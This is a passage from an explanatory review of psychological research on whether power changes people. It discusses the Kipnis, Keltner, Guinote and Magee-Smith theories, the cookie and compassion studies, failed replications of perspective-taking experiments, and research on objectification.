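Festa suggested other reasons why the effects might not have appeared. The leaders knew they were giving orders because an experimenter had told them to, so they had no need to explain their behaviour by deciding that the subordinates were incapable. The task also meant little to anyone. The only reward was a place in a lottery with a top prize of $100, and he thought paying each participant $50 for good work might have made the leaders feel that their control had achieved something. The subordinates also sat in the same room as the leaders and came from the same class, which probably made them harder to look down on than Kipnis's workers, who were only names.

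These are reasonable objections, but some also reduce the theory's practical importance. Real managers usually meet their staff, and many give orders because their own bosses expect them to. If the effects disappear under those conditions, they should be less common in offices than one would expect from the 1972 experiment.

### MacLellan's seven supervisors

Before attempting his own replication of the 1972 experiment in 2013, MacLellan searched for a published one and found none. None of the specialists he wrote to, including Deborah Gruenfeld and Jennifer Overbeck, knew of one either. There appears to have been no larger direct replication since.

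He ran a pilot with seven participants, whom he recruited by emailing the MBA and international development students at two universities and offering a $10 gift card for an hour's work. Each participant supervised two fictitious workers, who were supposedly solving sudoku puzzles in the next room, and emailed them between rounds. Four of the supervisors could offer a worker a $2 rise, threaten to deduct $2 or fire him, while the other three could only persuade.

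MacLellan reported that only two of 28 attempts to influence the workers used institutional power, one in each group. The one from the group without powers was a threat the supervisor had no authority to make. By contrast, Kipnis's supervisors had used their powers in 84 per cent of attempts. MacLellan thought it likely that management norms had changed in forty years.

The comparison is unfair because MacLellan counted only threats of punishment, while Kipnis's figure includes the use of rewards. All four of MacLellan's supervisors with powers offered their workers a pay rise for doing better, so by Kipnis's method all four used their powers. MacLellan also gives inconsistent rates for this group, one in 12 in his results and one in 16 in his abstract. The second is more likely, since four supervisors who each sent two emails to each of two workers would have made 16 attempts.

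The pilot found no evident difference between the groups in how they rated their workers, but with only seven participants it could hardly have done so. Even if all four supervisors with powers had rated their workers below all three of the others, the probability of such a split by chance would be 2 in 35, or 5.7 per cent, on a standard rank-order test, which is above the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance. Three participants also openly doubted that the workers existed. The pilot is too small to count against the original. Its main lesson is that anyone who repeats the experiment will need to pay participants more and give them a more convincing story.

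### What the pooled evidence says about devaluation

The broadest evidence comes from *Why's My Boss Always Holding Me Down* (1998), a meta-analysis in which Georgesen and Harris statistically combined the results of the available studies on power and performance evaluation. They found that people with more power evaluated others more negatively and themselves more positively. Fast and his colleagues still cited the meta-analysis in 2012 as evidence that power makes people more inclined to denigrate others.

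This supports the Kipnis prediction that Festa could not confirm. It also suggests that the 1972 experiment, which found that power did not change self-esteem, may have missed a real effect on how powerholders see themselves. However, rating one's own performance highly is not quite the same as having high self-esteem.

Georgesen and Harris also examined why some studies found larger effects than others, and found that differences in method mattered most. The average is therefore a poor guide to what would happen in a particular office. A researcher who gives supervisors control over unseen workers' pay may get a very different answer from one who puts classmates round a table and tells one of them to be bossy. The average may also be too high, because studies that find no effect are less likely to reach a journal and a meta-analysis can miss them. The two null results described above come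 from a doctoral dissertation and an undergraduate thesis.

Having power over people probably leads to somewhat lower ratings of their work. There is much weaker evidence that an autocratic manner has this effect without real power behind it. Lower ratings do not necessarily mean contempt, because part of the difference between people with more power and people with less may come from the less powerful. Someone who depends on a colleague's goodwill has a reason to rate that colleague generously, while a manager who depends on nobody is free to be blunt.

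## Why would power change a person, according to Keltner and his critics?

Kipnis's explanation begins with an order that somebody obeys. In 2003 Dacher Keltner, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed the approach-inhibition theory of power with Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson, which doesn't require an order. According to the theory, power changes the conditions a person lives in, which in turn change the person's mood, attention and self-restraint. Guinote (2017), in *How Power Affects People*, describes it as the dominant theory of the preceding decade, although she disagrees with part of it.

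### How the theory works

The theory borrows the psychologist Jeffrey Gray's idea that two systems in the brain regulate behaviour. The approach system responds to possible rewards and moves a person towards them. The inhibition system works like an alarm that interrupts what a person is doing, makes them watchful and worsens their mood.

Suppose a hospital puts Leila, one of its pharmacists, in charge of the pharmacy. Her pay rises, colleagues laugh at her jokes, and she now decides who works at Christmas. She has more rewards within reach, and fewer people can punish or obstruct her. According to the theory, this activates her approach system. She feels more cheerful, notices opportunities sooner and judges people faster, by rule of thumb. She watches her colleagues' moods less closely, because an annoyed colleague can no longer do her much harm, and she starts to think of them in terms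 of what they can do for her. With less to fear, she also restrains herself less, so she interrupts and teases people more. Her colleagues change in the opposite direction, becoming more anxious and careful, and better at working out what Leila thinks of them.

The 2003 article by Keltner and his co-authors contains twelve propositions and twenty-nine hypotheses, according to Psych Safety's summary, *Power, Approach, and Inhibition*. They supported these by reviewing existing research. In one study, US Supreme Court justices who wrote for a minority used more complex reasoning than those who wrote for a unanimous court. This fits the claim that people with less power think more carefully, but a case on which all the justices agree may simply need less argument.

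The theory predicts that the effects weaken when powerholders must answer for their decisions or could lose their position. *Illegitimacy Moderates the Effects of Power on Approach* (2008) reports four experiments that fit this prediction. Powerful participants behaved more boldly than powerless ones when power was legitimate, but the powerless were at least as bold when it was illegitimate. This may be because people who hold power without a right to it expect a challenge.

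### Where the theory departs from Kipnis

In Kipnis's chain, the powerholder begins to change only after using a strong tactic and getting the target to comply. On Keltner's theory, Leila should begin to change before she gives any orders. If he is right, a recall manipulation can produce real effects of power even though nobody commands anyone.

Keltner's theory also covers behavior unrelated to the subordinate. Kipnis had no reason to expect supervisors to eat more, flirt more or take more risks, because believing that your orders produced somebody else's work doesn't lead to any of these. He also said little about what happens to people without power, while half of Keltner's theory is about them. Keltner's theory also implies that power could make a generous person more generous, because disinhibited people act more readily on whatever inclinations they have.

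Kipnis's theory explains one finding that Keltner's doesn't. Strickland's supervisors came to distrust the worker they had watched more closely. A supervisor had the same power over both men, and presumably the same mood, so his approach system can't explain why he trusted one less than the other, but attribution can. The two theories are compatible, since both processes could operate in the same office.

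### The power paradox

Keltner later combined his theory with a claim about how people get power. He argues that people gain influence through empathy and generosity but that having power then weakens both, which he calls the power paradox.

Keltner, Van Kleef and colleagues (2008) give the reasoning for the first half in *A Reciprocal Influence Model of Social Power*. Among humans and other higher primates, subordinates can form alliances against a bully, so a group tends to give power to members who advance its interests. In a 1998 study of 48 members of a student fraternity, fellow members saw the more playful and engaging teasers as more powerful, whether the teasers were newcomers or established members. In 2001 Anderson and colleagues studied how hierarchies formed in a fraternity, a sorority and a mixed hall of residence. Extraverts in the fraternity and the sorority gained more standing,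 which the researchers measured by asking members to rate one another's influence, prominence and respect.

These studies are only loosely about kindness. Extraversion includes assertiveness and energy, and an extravert can be selfish. The teasers may have been playful because they already felt secure. Keltner described more direct evidence in Hidden Brain's *The Perils of Power*, an interview about his book on the paradox. Researchers had followed children through a school year and found that bullies attracted attention early, but empathetic and curious children rose further in the end.

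Being rated highly by classmates is closer to status than to power, because popularity gives a thirteen-year-old no control over anyone's pay. The interviewer, Shankar Vedantam, suggested that the route to a good reputation might differ from the route to power over people's livelihoods or freedom, and Keltner agreed. This concession weakens the paradox. If kindness earns respect, and control over other people's outcomes reduces kindness, the two claims concern different things and do not form a paradox.

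For the second half, Keltner relies mainly on experiments that randomly assign people power or a feeling of it. In one, participants compared themselves either with the very poor, which made them feel powerful, or with the elite. They then judged the emotions in photographs of faces from subtle movements around the eyes. Those who felt powerful did worse. However, the comparison gave participants no control over anyone. Schmid Mast, Jonas and Hall did put participants into high- and low-power positions, and found that power increased sensitivity to other people.

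None of the studies Keltner describes follows the same people as they gain power and then hold it. The research on rising shows who gains influence, while the experiments show what happens to people given power at random, whether or not they are kind. Someone who has spent years gaining influence by listening to others may keep the habit. Under the 2008 model, she even has a reason to, because a group can use gossip and reputation to restrain a leader who stops serving it.

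### The cookie study

The best-known evidence for the second half is an experiment with cookies. Keltner told Hidden Brain that the researchers put students in groups of three, randomly gave one of them power over the group, and set them the dull task of writing university policies. Halfway through, someone brought in five cookies, and each student took one. In pilot sessions nobody had taken the fourth cookie, so the researchers added a fifth so that nobody would have to take the last one. The student with power tended to take the fourth, and ate it with an open mouth, dropping crumbs.

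Keltner and his colleague Dan Ward never published the cookie experiment. The 2003 article cites an unpublished manuscript from 1998, and the data are lost, so nobody can now check how large the effect was or whether it was more than chance. A reply in *is the story of the fourth cookie true* (Johnson, 2021), a discussion on a question-and-answer website, points out that Keltner has sometimes said there were four cookies and sometimes five. It adds that a chart in the 2003 article shows powerful men eating fewer cookies than powerless men, which contradicts the article's description of the result.

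In a similar experiment, published later as *Legitimacy Crisis?*, other researchers offered three cookies to pairs of participants. Those with power ate 1.03 cookies on average and those without ate 0.68, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Almost all of the difference came from sessions in which the researchers had not explained why one person had the power, where the averages were 1.27 and 0.45, from only about 23 people. When participants heard an explanation, the averages were 0.90 and 0.77, and the difference was not significant.

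So there is some published evidence that powerful people take more for themselves, but only when no reason is given for their position. This is hard to reconcile with the illegitimacy experiments, in which the powerful were bolder when they had a right to their position. Unexplained power is not the same as illegitimate power, so the results do not flatly contradict each other, but it is hard to see how the theory would have predicted both.

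### Expensive cars and charitable donations

Keltner also draws on studies of social class that he ran with Paul Piff and others. In one, a student stood at a pedestrian crossing beside the Berkeley campus while another hid in the bushes and noted each car's type and whether it stopped, as the law required. All the drivers of the cheapest cars stopped, but 46.2 per cent of those in the most expensive ones drove through.

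Piff, Keltner and their colleagues published this in 2012 as one of seven studies in *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior*. They sorted the 152 cars they observed into five grades, so the figures for the top and bottom grades come from small groups. For example, 46.2 per cent could mean six drivers out of 13, or 12 out of 26. The hidden student could also see how expensive a car was when deciding whether it had failed to stop.

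Another of the seven studies tested cheating. A computer showed 195 adults five rolls of a die, and they reported the total themselves. They believed that a higher total would improve their chance of winning a $50 prize. The total was always 12, so anyone who reported more was lying. People who placed themselves higher in society tended to report higher totals.

Martin Korndörfer, Boris Egloff and Stefan Schmukle (2015), in *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class on Prosocial Behavior*, found the opposite pattern for helpful conduct. They ran eight studies on large representative samples from several countries. Higher-class people were mostly more likely to give to charity, and they gave a larger share of their income, so having more money doesn't fully explain the result. They also volunteered more and were more trusting and trustworthy with a stranger in an economic game. Higher-class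 people did not behave less prosocially in any analysis, although Piff's results would suggest that they should.

Donating to charity and stopping for pedestrians are different acts, so both sets of results could be right. But Korndörfer and his colleagues had thousands of participants in most of their studies and did not rely on drivers passing one campus. Their work makes it unlikely that wealthy people are less generous in general.

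Even a firm result about class would be weak evidence about power. Class combines income, education and occupation, none of which necessarily gives a person control over anyone. A retired dentist with a Mercedes may have nobody depending on her, while a foreman in an old van decides which labourers work that week. Class is also correlated with upbringing, so if Mercedes drivers do ignore pedestrians more often, bad manners learned in childhood would explain it just as well as power.

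### Goals and distance

Guinote accepts that power activates the approach system, but disagrees with Keltner about what powerful people then pursue. In his account, they seek rewards and enjoy good moods. She argues that they pursue whatever goal is active at the time, which usually comes from their role, task or inclinations and often involves no pleasure. They start on that goal sooner, work harder at it and ignore anything irrelevant to it.

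If Leila's main goal is to cut dispensing errors, she may become tireless about checking procedures and forget that a colleague's father has just died. If it is to train junior pharmacists, she will probably listen to them more closely than she did before her promotion. Keltner's theory, by contrast, suggests she will listen less in both cases unless something restrains her.

Some evidence favours Guinote here. Brauer and Bourhis (2006), in *Social power*, conclude that powerful people generally judge others more negatively and rely more on stereotypes. But they also describe a 2001 study by Overbeck and Park. When the situation made powerful participants responsible for someone's welfare, a goal that requires attention to people, they were more likely to see their subordinates as individuals.

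In *The Social Distance Theory of Power* (2013), Joe Magee and Pamela Smith begin with unequal dependence. The staff need Leila more than she needs them, so she feels more distant from them than they feel from her. That distance makes her think more abstractly, about staffing levels rather than Tuesday's rota. Smith had already linked power, distance and abstract thinking in a 2006 article with Yaacov Trope. Magee and Smith put distance at the beginning of the process and don't need contempt to explain it, whereas Kipnis put it at the end, as a result of contempt.

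Their theory fits two results that Kipnis's does not easily explain. Brief, Aldag and Russell's nurses showed distance without most of the other metamorphic effects, and Festa's autocratic leaders, on whom nobody depended for pay or a job, showed no extra distance. But neither group of researchers was testing social distance theory, and fitting existing results is weaker evidence for a theory than predicting new ones.

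The theories differ most clearly over what would keep a powerholder considerate.

| Theory | What starts the change | What should keep the powerholder considerate |
|---|---|---|
| Kipnis | The target obeys a strong tactic | Believing that the target acted freely |
| Keltner | More rewards and fewer constraints | Having to answer to others, or a risk of losing power |
| Guinote | A goal that is active at the time | A goal that requires attention to people |
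| Magee and Smith | The target needs the powerholder more than the reverse | Depending on the target in return |

In *Power leads to action because it releases the psychological brakes on action*, Pike and Galinsky (2020) offer another explanation for boldness. They argue that power makes failure seem less likely and less painful, hides other people's views, and removes distractions. If so, Leila would act more freely without wanting anything more than she did before. They also doubt that researchers have established any link between power and the approach system.

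### What the pooled studies favour

In October 2025 Tyler Sabey, who studies management at Arizona State University, and his colleagues published the first meta-analysis of Keltner's whole theory. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* combines 1,712 effects from 813 samples totaling 269,534 participants. The pooled results support the theory. People with more power pay more attention to rewards, feel better and act with less inhibition, while people with less power show the opposite pattern. Power is linked more strongly to approach than to inhibition.

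This last result counts somewhat against Pike and Galinsky. If power mainly weakened inhibition, it should reduce attention to threats more than it increases attention to rewards. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), which explains the findings, reports the reverse. The behavioural evidence is less helpful because the meta-analysis counts disinhibited behaviour as approach, though weakened inhibition would also produce it.

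Sabey and his colleagues also found that power affects behaviour largely through emotion and less through thought. This favours Keltner, who gave good moods a central part, over Guinote, who played them down. But the finding comes from a statistical model of correlations, so whether the emotion or the behaviour came first is as uncertain as in the paper-aeroplane experiment. People who act boldly and get their way may feel cheerful as a result.

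Sabey's own conclusion is closer to Guinote's. "Power is like caffeine," he says, because it strengthens what is already there, and the studies link power to helping as well as to aggression and sexual harassment. Those average effects do not quite establish his claim, because they would look the same if power made everyone somewhat more helpful and somewhat more aggressive. To show that power magnifies character, researchers need to measure character first.

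The pooled evidence supports the second half of the power paradox less well. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 effects from 48 papers on briefly induced power, with 14,871 participants in total. On average, power had no significant effect on helping, giving or cooperating. If holding power reliably eroded generosity within minutes, as the cookie story suggests, the average should have shown a drop.

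Zhu and colleagues did find that the effect of power differed greatly depending on whether other people could see the behaviour. Power increased it by 0.75 standard deviations when they could, but the estimate was −0.37 when they couldn't, with a margin of error that just included zero. Keltner could explain this by saying that praise is a reward, and Guinote by saying that powerful people have the goal of looking good. But the 0.75 figure is fragile because it rests on ten effects from four papers. Two of those papers seem to report the same pair of experiments, since their group sizes and shares of women are identical. The list of effects also gives some negative values entirely positive margins of error, which is impossible, so at least some of the printed signs are wrong.

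Sabey's link between power and helping does not contradict the null result. His meta-analysis also covers people who already have power, and helpful people are more likely to gain power if Keltner is right about the first half of the paradox.

Helping poses another problem for the theory because researchers classify it differently. Wei and Jiao (2024), in *Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power*, pooled 261 effects on behaviour and classified helping and altruism as forms of inhibition, which power should reduce. Sabey treats helping as one of the actions that power encourages. If either generosity or selfishness in a powerful person can support the theory, depending on the classification, the theory does not predict which to expect.

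Wei and Jiao found a correlation of 0.20 between power and approach behaviour overall. The correlation was almost the same for useful actions such as speaking up (0.21) and harmful ones such as dishonesty (0.19). They also compared people's actual position with their feeling of power. The feeling accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in approach behaviour that the two together explained. Part of that gap may come from confident people who describe themselves as both influential and bold. But if the rest is real, a manager who feels powerless may show few of the changes that Keltner predicts, however many people depend on her.

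## Does power reduce compassion for people in distress?

Suppose a nurse tells her ward manager that her mother is dying. The manager might not notice how upset she is. He might notice but feel nothing. Or he might feel for her and still refuse to change her shifts. People call all three a lack of empathy, but a manager can fail in one way and not the others. If he does feel for her, he may catch her distress and become upset himself, or he may feel compassion, a concern for her that doesn't require him to be upset.

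In 2008, Van Kleef, Oveis, Keltner and colleagues measured power and compassion in *Power, Distress, and Compassion*. They used approach-inhibition theory to predict that people with more power would respond less to a stranger's suffering.

### Conversations about suffering

The researchers put 118 undergraduates into random same-sex pairs of strangers and seated each pair face to face, about two feet apart. The students first rated statements about their sense of power, such as "I can get people to listen to what I say". They then wrote for three minutes about an event from the past five years that had caused them great emotional pain, and took turns telling each other about it for about five minutes each. Thirty per cent of the stories were about serious illness or death, and another 20 per cent were about break-ups and other conflicts in close relationships. After each turn, both students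 rated their own distress, and the listener also rated their own compassion.

The table shows how the listener's response changed as the speaker's distress rose.

| Listener's response | Low sense of power | High sense of power |
|---|---|---|
| Own distress | 0.36 | −0.02 |
| Compassion | 0.31 | −0.19 |
| Calming of the heart | −0.22 | 0.37 |

These figures are standardised slopes. The 0.31 means that when a speaker's distress was one standard deviation higher, a low-power listener's compassion was 0.31 standard deviations higher, or a little under half a point on the seven-point scale. Only 0.36, 0.31 and 0.37 differ significantly from zero. The study therefore shows that high-power listeners' compassion did not rise significantly with a speaker's distress, not that it fell.

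Two coders who didn't know the hypotheses watched the recordings and rated how intense each story was. The high-power listeners had heard more intense stories, so milder stories can't explain the difference.

"Low power" is relative here. The students' average sense of power was 5.19 out of 7, with a standard deviation of 0.93. If the researchers followed the usual practice of comparing people one standard deviation below the average with people one above it, their typical low-power listener scored about 4.3, slightly above the middle of the scale. The study therefore compared students who felt moderately influential with students who felt very influential.

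The heart speeds up a little when a person breathes in and slows down when they breathe out. The size of this fluctuation, called respiratory sinus arrhythmia, indicates how strongly the vagus nerve is acting on the heart. The nerve slows the heart and relaxes the body. The researchers measured the fluctuation while participants quietly filled in forms, then subtracted this baseline from the measurement for the first two minutes of each conversation.

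Among high-power listeners, the vagus nerve slowed the heart more when the speaker was more distressed. Van Kleef and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that these listeners were regulating their emotions. In an earlier experiment, women told to control their emotions while discussing an upsetting film showed the same change. But a person's heart may also slow because they are at ease. The heart-rate fluctuation used to measure this effect also depends on breathing, which changes when a person talks, and listeners could ask questions.

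### Mood, perception or lack of interest

Van Kleef and colleagues considered three reasons why high-power listeners might respond less. One was that they arrived in a better mood, and before the conversations they did report more positive emotion, less distress and less compassion than other participants. But adjusting for these starting emotions did not weaken the results. The coefficient for power went from −0.18 to −0.20 for distress and from −0.22 to −0.25 for compassion.

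Another possibility was that listeners with a higher sense of power failed to see how upset the speaker was. The researchers compared each speaker's own distress rating with the listener's guess. The correlation was 0.22 in the half of the sample with the higher sense of power and 0.24 in the other half, so neither half guessed well. The researchers concluded that perception did not explain the result. That is reasonable, but with about 59 people in each half, the study could have missed a true difference of 0.3 between the correlations in either direction.

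The researchers favoured the remaining explanation, that people with a high sense of power are less interested in befriending a stranger. After the conversations, high-power participants were less keen to get to know their partners, and speakers felt less connected to high-power listeners. When the researchers adjusted for the wish to befriend the partner, the slopes for low-power listeners shrank to nearly zero (−0.07 for distress and −0.01 for compassion), and the heart response of high-power listeners disappeared.

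The researchers asked about friendship after the conversations, which weakens this argument. Someone who has just been moved by a stranger's story will probably want to see that person again. If compassion produces the wish for friendship, adjusting for the wish will remove the effect just as it would if the wish had come first. The friendship scale also included the statement "I feel close to the other participant", which someone who felt compassion would probably agree with.

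The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the heart data, because a listener who doesn't care has no emotion to regulate. High-power listeners may have begun to feel distress and then dampened it because they didn't want to get involved, but the study can't show whether this happened.

A later article, *Power gets you high* (van Kleef, Oveis and colleagues, 2015), gives some support to the idea that high-power people are less interested in others generally. It found that people with a higher sense of power took more inspiration from their own stories than from their partners'. So they may respond as weakly to a stranger's success as to a stranger's suffering.

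### Nobody was in charge

The listeners in the 2008 study had no control over the speakers. They couldn't grade them, pay them or give them orders, and they swapped roles after a few minutes. The study measured power only with a questionnaire, so it shows something that goes with feeling influential and cannot show an effect of command.

People who feel influential differ from others in many ways. Van Kleef and colleagues pointed out that such people may already have good friends and little need for more, or may not want to spoil a good mood. The researchers defended the questionnaire by arguing that its scores correlate with people's actual rank and predict the same behaviour as power that an experimenter assigns. But that doesn't rule out another cause in this case, and they called for studies that assign power at random.

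Other writers have been less careful. *On power and its corrupting effects*, a 2023 review, cites the study as evidence that "powerholders" may feel less distress and compassion at other people's pain, but the study had no powerholders in the sense that most social psychologists use the word.

### The letter E and the sarcastic email

In 2006 Adam Galinsky, Joe Magee, Ena Inesi and Deborah Gruenfeld published experiments that manipulated power to test whether it makes people worse at seeing things from someone else's point of view. The experiments did not measure compassion.

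In the best-known experiment, 57 participants recalled either having power over someone or being in someone else's power, and then drew a capital E on their own foreheads. They could draw it to read correctly from their own point of view, which made it backwards for anyone facing them, or draw it so that others could read it. In the high-power group, 33 per cent drew it from their own point of view, against 12 per cent of the low-power group, a difference of only a handful of people in a sample this small.

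In another experiment, 42 students did the same kind of writing task and then read a story in which they and a colleague have a bad meal at a restaurant that the colleague's friend recommended. The colleague then emails the friend to say that it was "marvelous, just marvelous". The reader knows that this is sarcasm, but the friend has no way of knowing. Participants in the high-power group expected the friend to find the message less sincere, rating it 3.74 on average against 4.84 in the low-power group, a difference of 0.77 standard deviations. They had apparently forgotten that the friend did not know the meal was bad.

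Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016) repeated the restaurant experiment in *Many Labs 3* with 2,969 people at 20 North American institutions and online. The two groups averaged 3.75 and 3.80, a difference of 0.03 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.10. Only one of the 21 samples showed a significant difference in the predicted direction.

The high-power average was almost exactly the same as in 2006, but the low-power average was a full point lower. The unusual answers in the original study therefore came from the students who remembered being powerless, probably about 20 people.

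The replication team had consulted Galinsky and Inesi about the design. The team also looked for the effect among people who had written more about their experience of power, and did not find it. Lammers, Dubois, Galinsky and colleagues replied in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* (2017) that the effect of recalling an experience of power depends on how easily the memory comes to mind.

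The E experiment has also failed to replicate. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated it in person and ran a modified version online with American and British participants. Only the American online sample leaned in the predicted direction. The overall odds ratio was 0.85, with a margin of error from 0.55 to 1.33, where 1 means no difference between the groups. The original percentages give a ratio of about 3.6, and the new results rule out an effect that large in either direction. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no successful repetition of any of the 2006 experiments.

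Writing about a time when one had power therefore probably has little or no effect on the ability to take another person's point of view, at least in tasks like these. We can't infer anything about compassion from these tasks in any case, because a con artist, for example, can be very good at working out what other people know without caring about their distress.

### Can powerful people read emotions?

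Galinsky and his colleagues also tested how well people recognise emotions. According to *How Social Power Affects the Processing of Angry Expressions* (2021), some participants recalled having power over another person and others wrote about the previous day. Those who recalled power judged other people's emotional expressions less accurately. Unlike the restaurant experiment, this one had a neutral comparison group.

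Schmid Mast, Jonas and Hall found the opposite. Their three experiments comparing high and low power had 306 participants in total. Each used a different test of accuracy, so the result is less likely to be due to a quirk of one method.

Pooled results suggest that neither side has found a large effect. *The Role of Social Power in Neural Responses to Others' Pain* (Ma, Wu and Zhang, 2019) cites a meta-analysis with an average correlation of 0.07 between power and accuracy, a tiny advantage for the more powerful.

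The meta-analysis averaged somewhat conflicting results from studies of social class, dominant personality, and power assigned by experimenters. On standard tests, people of higher social class read emotional cues somewhat better. Participants assigned to a higher position were better at remembering what others had said, but worse at judging what their partners felt in live conversations.

The live conversations seem closest to real life, but they have a serious flaw, because accuracy depends on the person showing the emotion as well as the person reading it. If a junior doctor hides her anger from a consultant, he will misjudge it however closely he watches. A study that counts only his errors will make it look as if power has had a metamorphic effect on him by dulling his perception, when in fact his power has made her more guarded.

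### Mirroring other people

Bombari and colleagues, in *How interpersonal power affects empathic accuracy*, consider whether power has different effects on two ways of understanding others. People can reason about what someone else is thinking, or they can mirror the other person, so that seeing an action or emotion sets off something similar in themselves. Mirroring is closer to sharing distress than what the tests described so far measure, and several researchers have looked for effects of power on it.

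In *Power changes how the brain responds to others* (2014), Jeremy Hogeveen, Michael Inzlicht and Sukhvinder Obhi measured motor resonance, which is activity in the brain's action networks while a person watches someone else act. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Power Can Literally Go to Your Head*, participants wrote about having power, about someone having power over them, or about the previous day, and then watched a video of a person squeezing a rubber ball. During the video, the researchers used magnetic stimulation to measure how strongly participants' brains responded. Those who had written about having power showed less resonance than those who had written about lacking it.

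The Association's article goes well beyond this evidence in concluding that feeling powerful can impede the brain's "empathic functioning". The person in the video was not suffering, and squeezing a ball expresses no particular emotion. A weaker response to a moving hand might go with a weaker response to a crying colleague, but the experiment did not test that.

The effect also doesn't seem to extend to a simple form of imitation. Farmer, Carr and colleagues (2016), in *Status and Power Do Not Modulate Automatic Imitation of Intransitive Hand Movements*, used the fact that people are slower to press a key with one finger while they watch somebody move a different finger. If power weakens mirroring, the other person's finger should distract powerful people less. In one experiment, participants had more or less power than the people on the screen in a card-choosing task. In another, they wrote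 the usual essays. Neither procedure changed how much they imitated, and neither did status in three other experiments. In all five, the statistical analysis favoured the conclusion that there was no effect. These experiments did not repeat Hogeveen's, though, and moving a finger, like squeezing a ball, involves little emotion.

Farmer and colleagues describe a more relevant experiment, in which Carr, Winkielman and Oveis recorded the activity of participants' smiling muscles. Powerful participants returned the smiles of people with low power normally, but did not return those of other powerful people. If power simply made people unresponsive to those below them, the powerful participants should have responded less to the low-power faces.

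Ma and colleagues came closer to testing a response to suffering. They asked 38 students to recall having or lacking power, then recorded their brain activity while they looked at pictures of hands and feet, some of them in painful situations. The students' brains responded differently to the painful and harmless pictures at two stages. Power did not significantly affect this difference at any stage, and the two groups rated the painful pictures as similarly painful. But with only 19 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Pictures of hands and feet may also be a poor test of how people respond to someone describing a bereavement.

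The most recent experiment appears to show a very large effect. In *The impact of power on implicit attitudes toward violence*, Guo and Yun (2026) had 146 students recall having or lacking power and then rate statements such as "Right now, I feel sensitive to others' emotions". The high-power group averaged 4.14 out of 7 and the low-power group 5.33, a difference of 1.45 standard deviations.

Feeling powerful is unlikely to have caused the whole difference in how sensitive the students rated themselves. The essays changed how powerful they felt by only 0.55 standard deviations, less than half their effect on the sensitivity ratings. Describing being at someone's mercy probably also made students think about feelings, and some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Guo and Yun had no neutral group, so powerlessness may have raised the ratings without power lowering them. The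 students also rated their sensitivity without seeing anyone in distress.

### From feeling to helping

A manager's compassion for the nurse may not determine whether the manager helps her. Van Kleef and colleagues could not study this because their listeners had no opportunity to help. They suggested that differences in compassion might lead powerful people to punish others more harshly or share resources differently, but had no data on either.

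Longmire and Harrison (2018), in *Seeing their side versus feeling their pain*, combined 304 samples in a meta-analysis of perspective-taking and empathic concern at work. People who took others' perspectives more, or felt more empathic concern, were more supportive of others. If power substantially reduced compassion, powerful people should help less, other things being equal.

But Zhu, He and Sun's meta-analysis, described in the previous section, found that briefly induced power had, on average, no significant effect on helping, giving or cooperating. Power may not reduce compassion much, or it may reduce compassion while also making people readier to act, so that the two effects roughly cancel out. The second explanation fits Keltner's theory, but studies that measured only helping can't confirm it.

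Sharing someone's distress is not always useful. A ward manager who became as upset as every nurse who came to see him would soon be unable to do his job. If high-power listeners do calm themselves when others suffer, some of them may think more clearly about what to do. The speakers in the 2008 study did feel less connected to high-power listeners. That matters more to someone who wants company than to someone who wants practical help, such as a week off.

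Power also changes what a person can do. A colleague who shares the nurse's grief can only offer to swap a shift, while the manager can rewrite the rota. To find out whether command makes people neglect those who suffer, researchers would have to give participants real control over someone, let that person become distressed, and record separately what the participants noticed, felt and did. None of the experiments described here did all of this.

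## Do powerholders see other people as tools?

A manager who feels little for her staff can still take a close interest in them because she needs their work. Kipnis wrote in 1972 that supervisors with institutional powers viewed their workers as objects of manipulation. In *Power and the objectification of social targets*, Gruenfeld, Inesi, Magee and colleagues (2008) developed a similar idea into a theory of what attracts powerful people to others.

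The researchers define objectification as treating people as means to an end. The observer mentally splits a person into parts and attends to the parts that serve the observer's goals. A head chef who sees a new cook as a fast pair of hands is objectifying him in this sense, even if she is polite to him and pays him well. They predicted that power would draw people towards anyone useful, regardless of that person's other qualities.

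### Useful people and pleasant people

*Objects of Power*, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, reports that Gruenfeld and her colleagues ran six studies and found that executives were more inclined than MBA students to see their relationships as a means to their own success. But people who cultivate useful contacts may be more likely to become executives.

The researchers therefore also ran experiments that varied how powerful participants felt and whether they had a work, sexual or social goal. Participants who felt powerful preferred people who could advance their goals, even if those people weren't very nice. Usefulness influenced them more than it influenced participants with little power or those in a baseline condition. The effect was linked to having an active goal, and it appeared with several ways of making participants feel powerful and several kinds of useful quality.

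Leila, the newly promoted hospital pharmacist, might want to reduce stock errors. One colleague understands the stock software but is rude to everyone. Another is kind but hopeless with computers. If the theory is right, her promotion should make her more eager to work with the rude colleague and less interested in the kind one.

This is different from contempt. Suppose ordinary pharmacists rate their wish to work with the expert at 5 out of 7 and with the novice at 4, while managers give them 6 and 3. Both groups average 4.5, so the managers are no colder towards their colleagues overall, but usefulness makes three times as much difference to their ratings. If managers despised their staff or wanted to avoid them, as Kipnis predicted, both of their ratings should be lower than the pharmacists'. Contempt should also outlast the task, whereas Leila may lose interest in the expert once the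 software works.

### What the questionnaire measures

Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2018), in *Low power individuals in social power research*, repeated the writing task and questionnaire from one of the original studies with two online samples of 900 people each. They randomly assigned participants to describe a subordinate, a peer or a boss. Half of each sample then completed the ten-item objectification questionnaire about that person. One item is "I tend to contact this person when I need something from him/her", and another is about whether the relationship matters because it helps the participant accomplish goals.

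The table shows the average scores on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Person described | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Subordinate | 4.54 | 4.43 |
| Peer | 3.93 | 3.81 |
| Boss | 4.43 | 4.55 |

The original result held up. People objectified subordinates more than peers by 0.71 standard deviations in the first sample and 0.67 in the second, for which the researchers had registered their predictions and analysis in advance. But people objectified their bosses just as much as their subordinates. A further sample of 259 people showed the same pattern. None of the 13 earlier studies of power and objectification that Schaerer and colleagues found had compared low power with equal power, so they could not have detected this.

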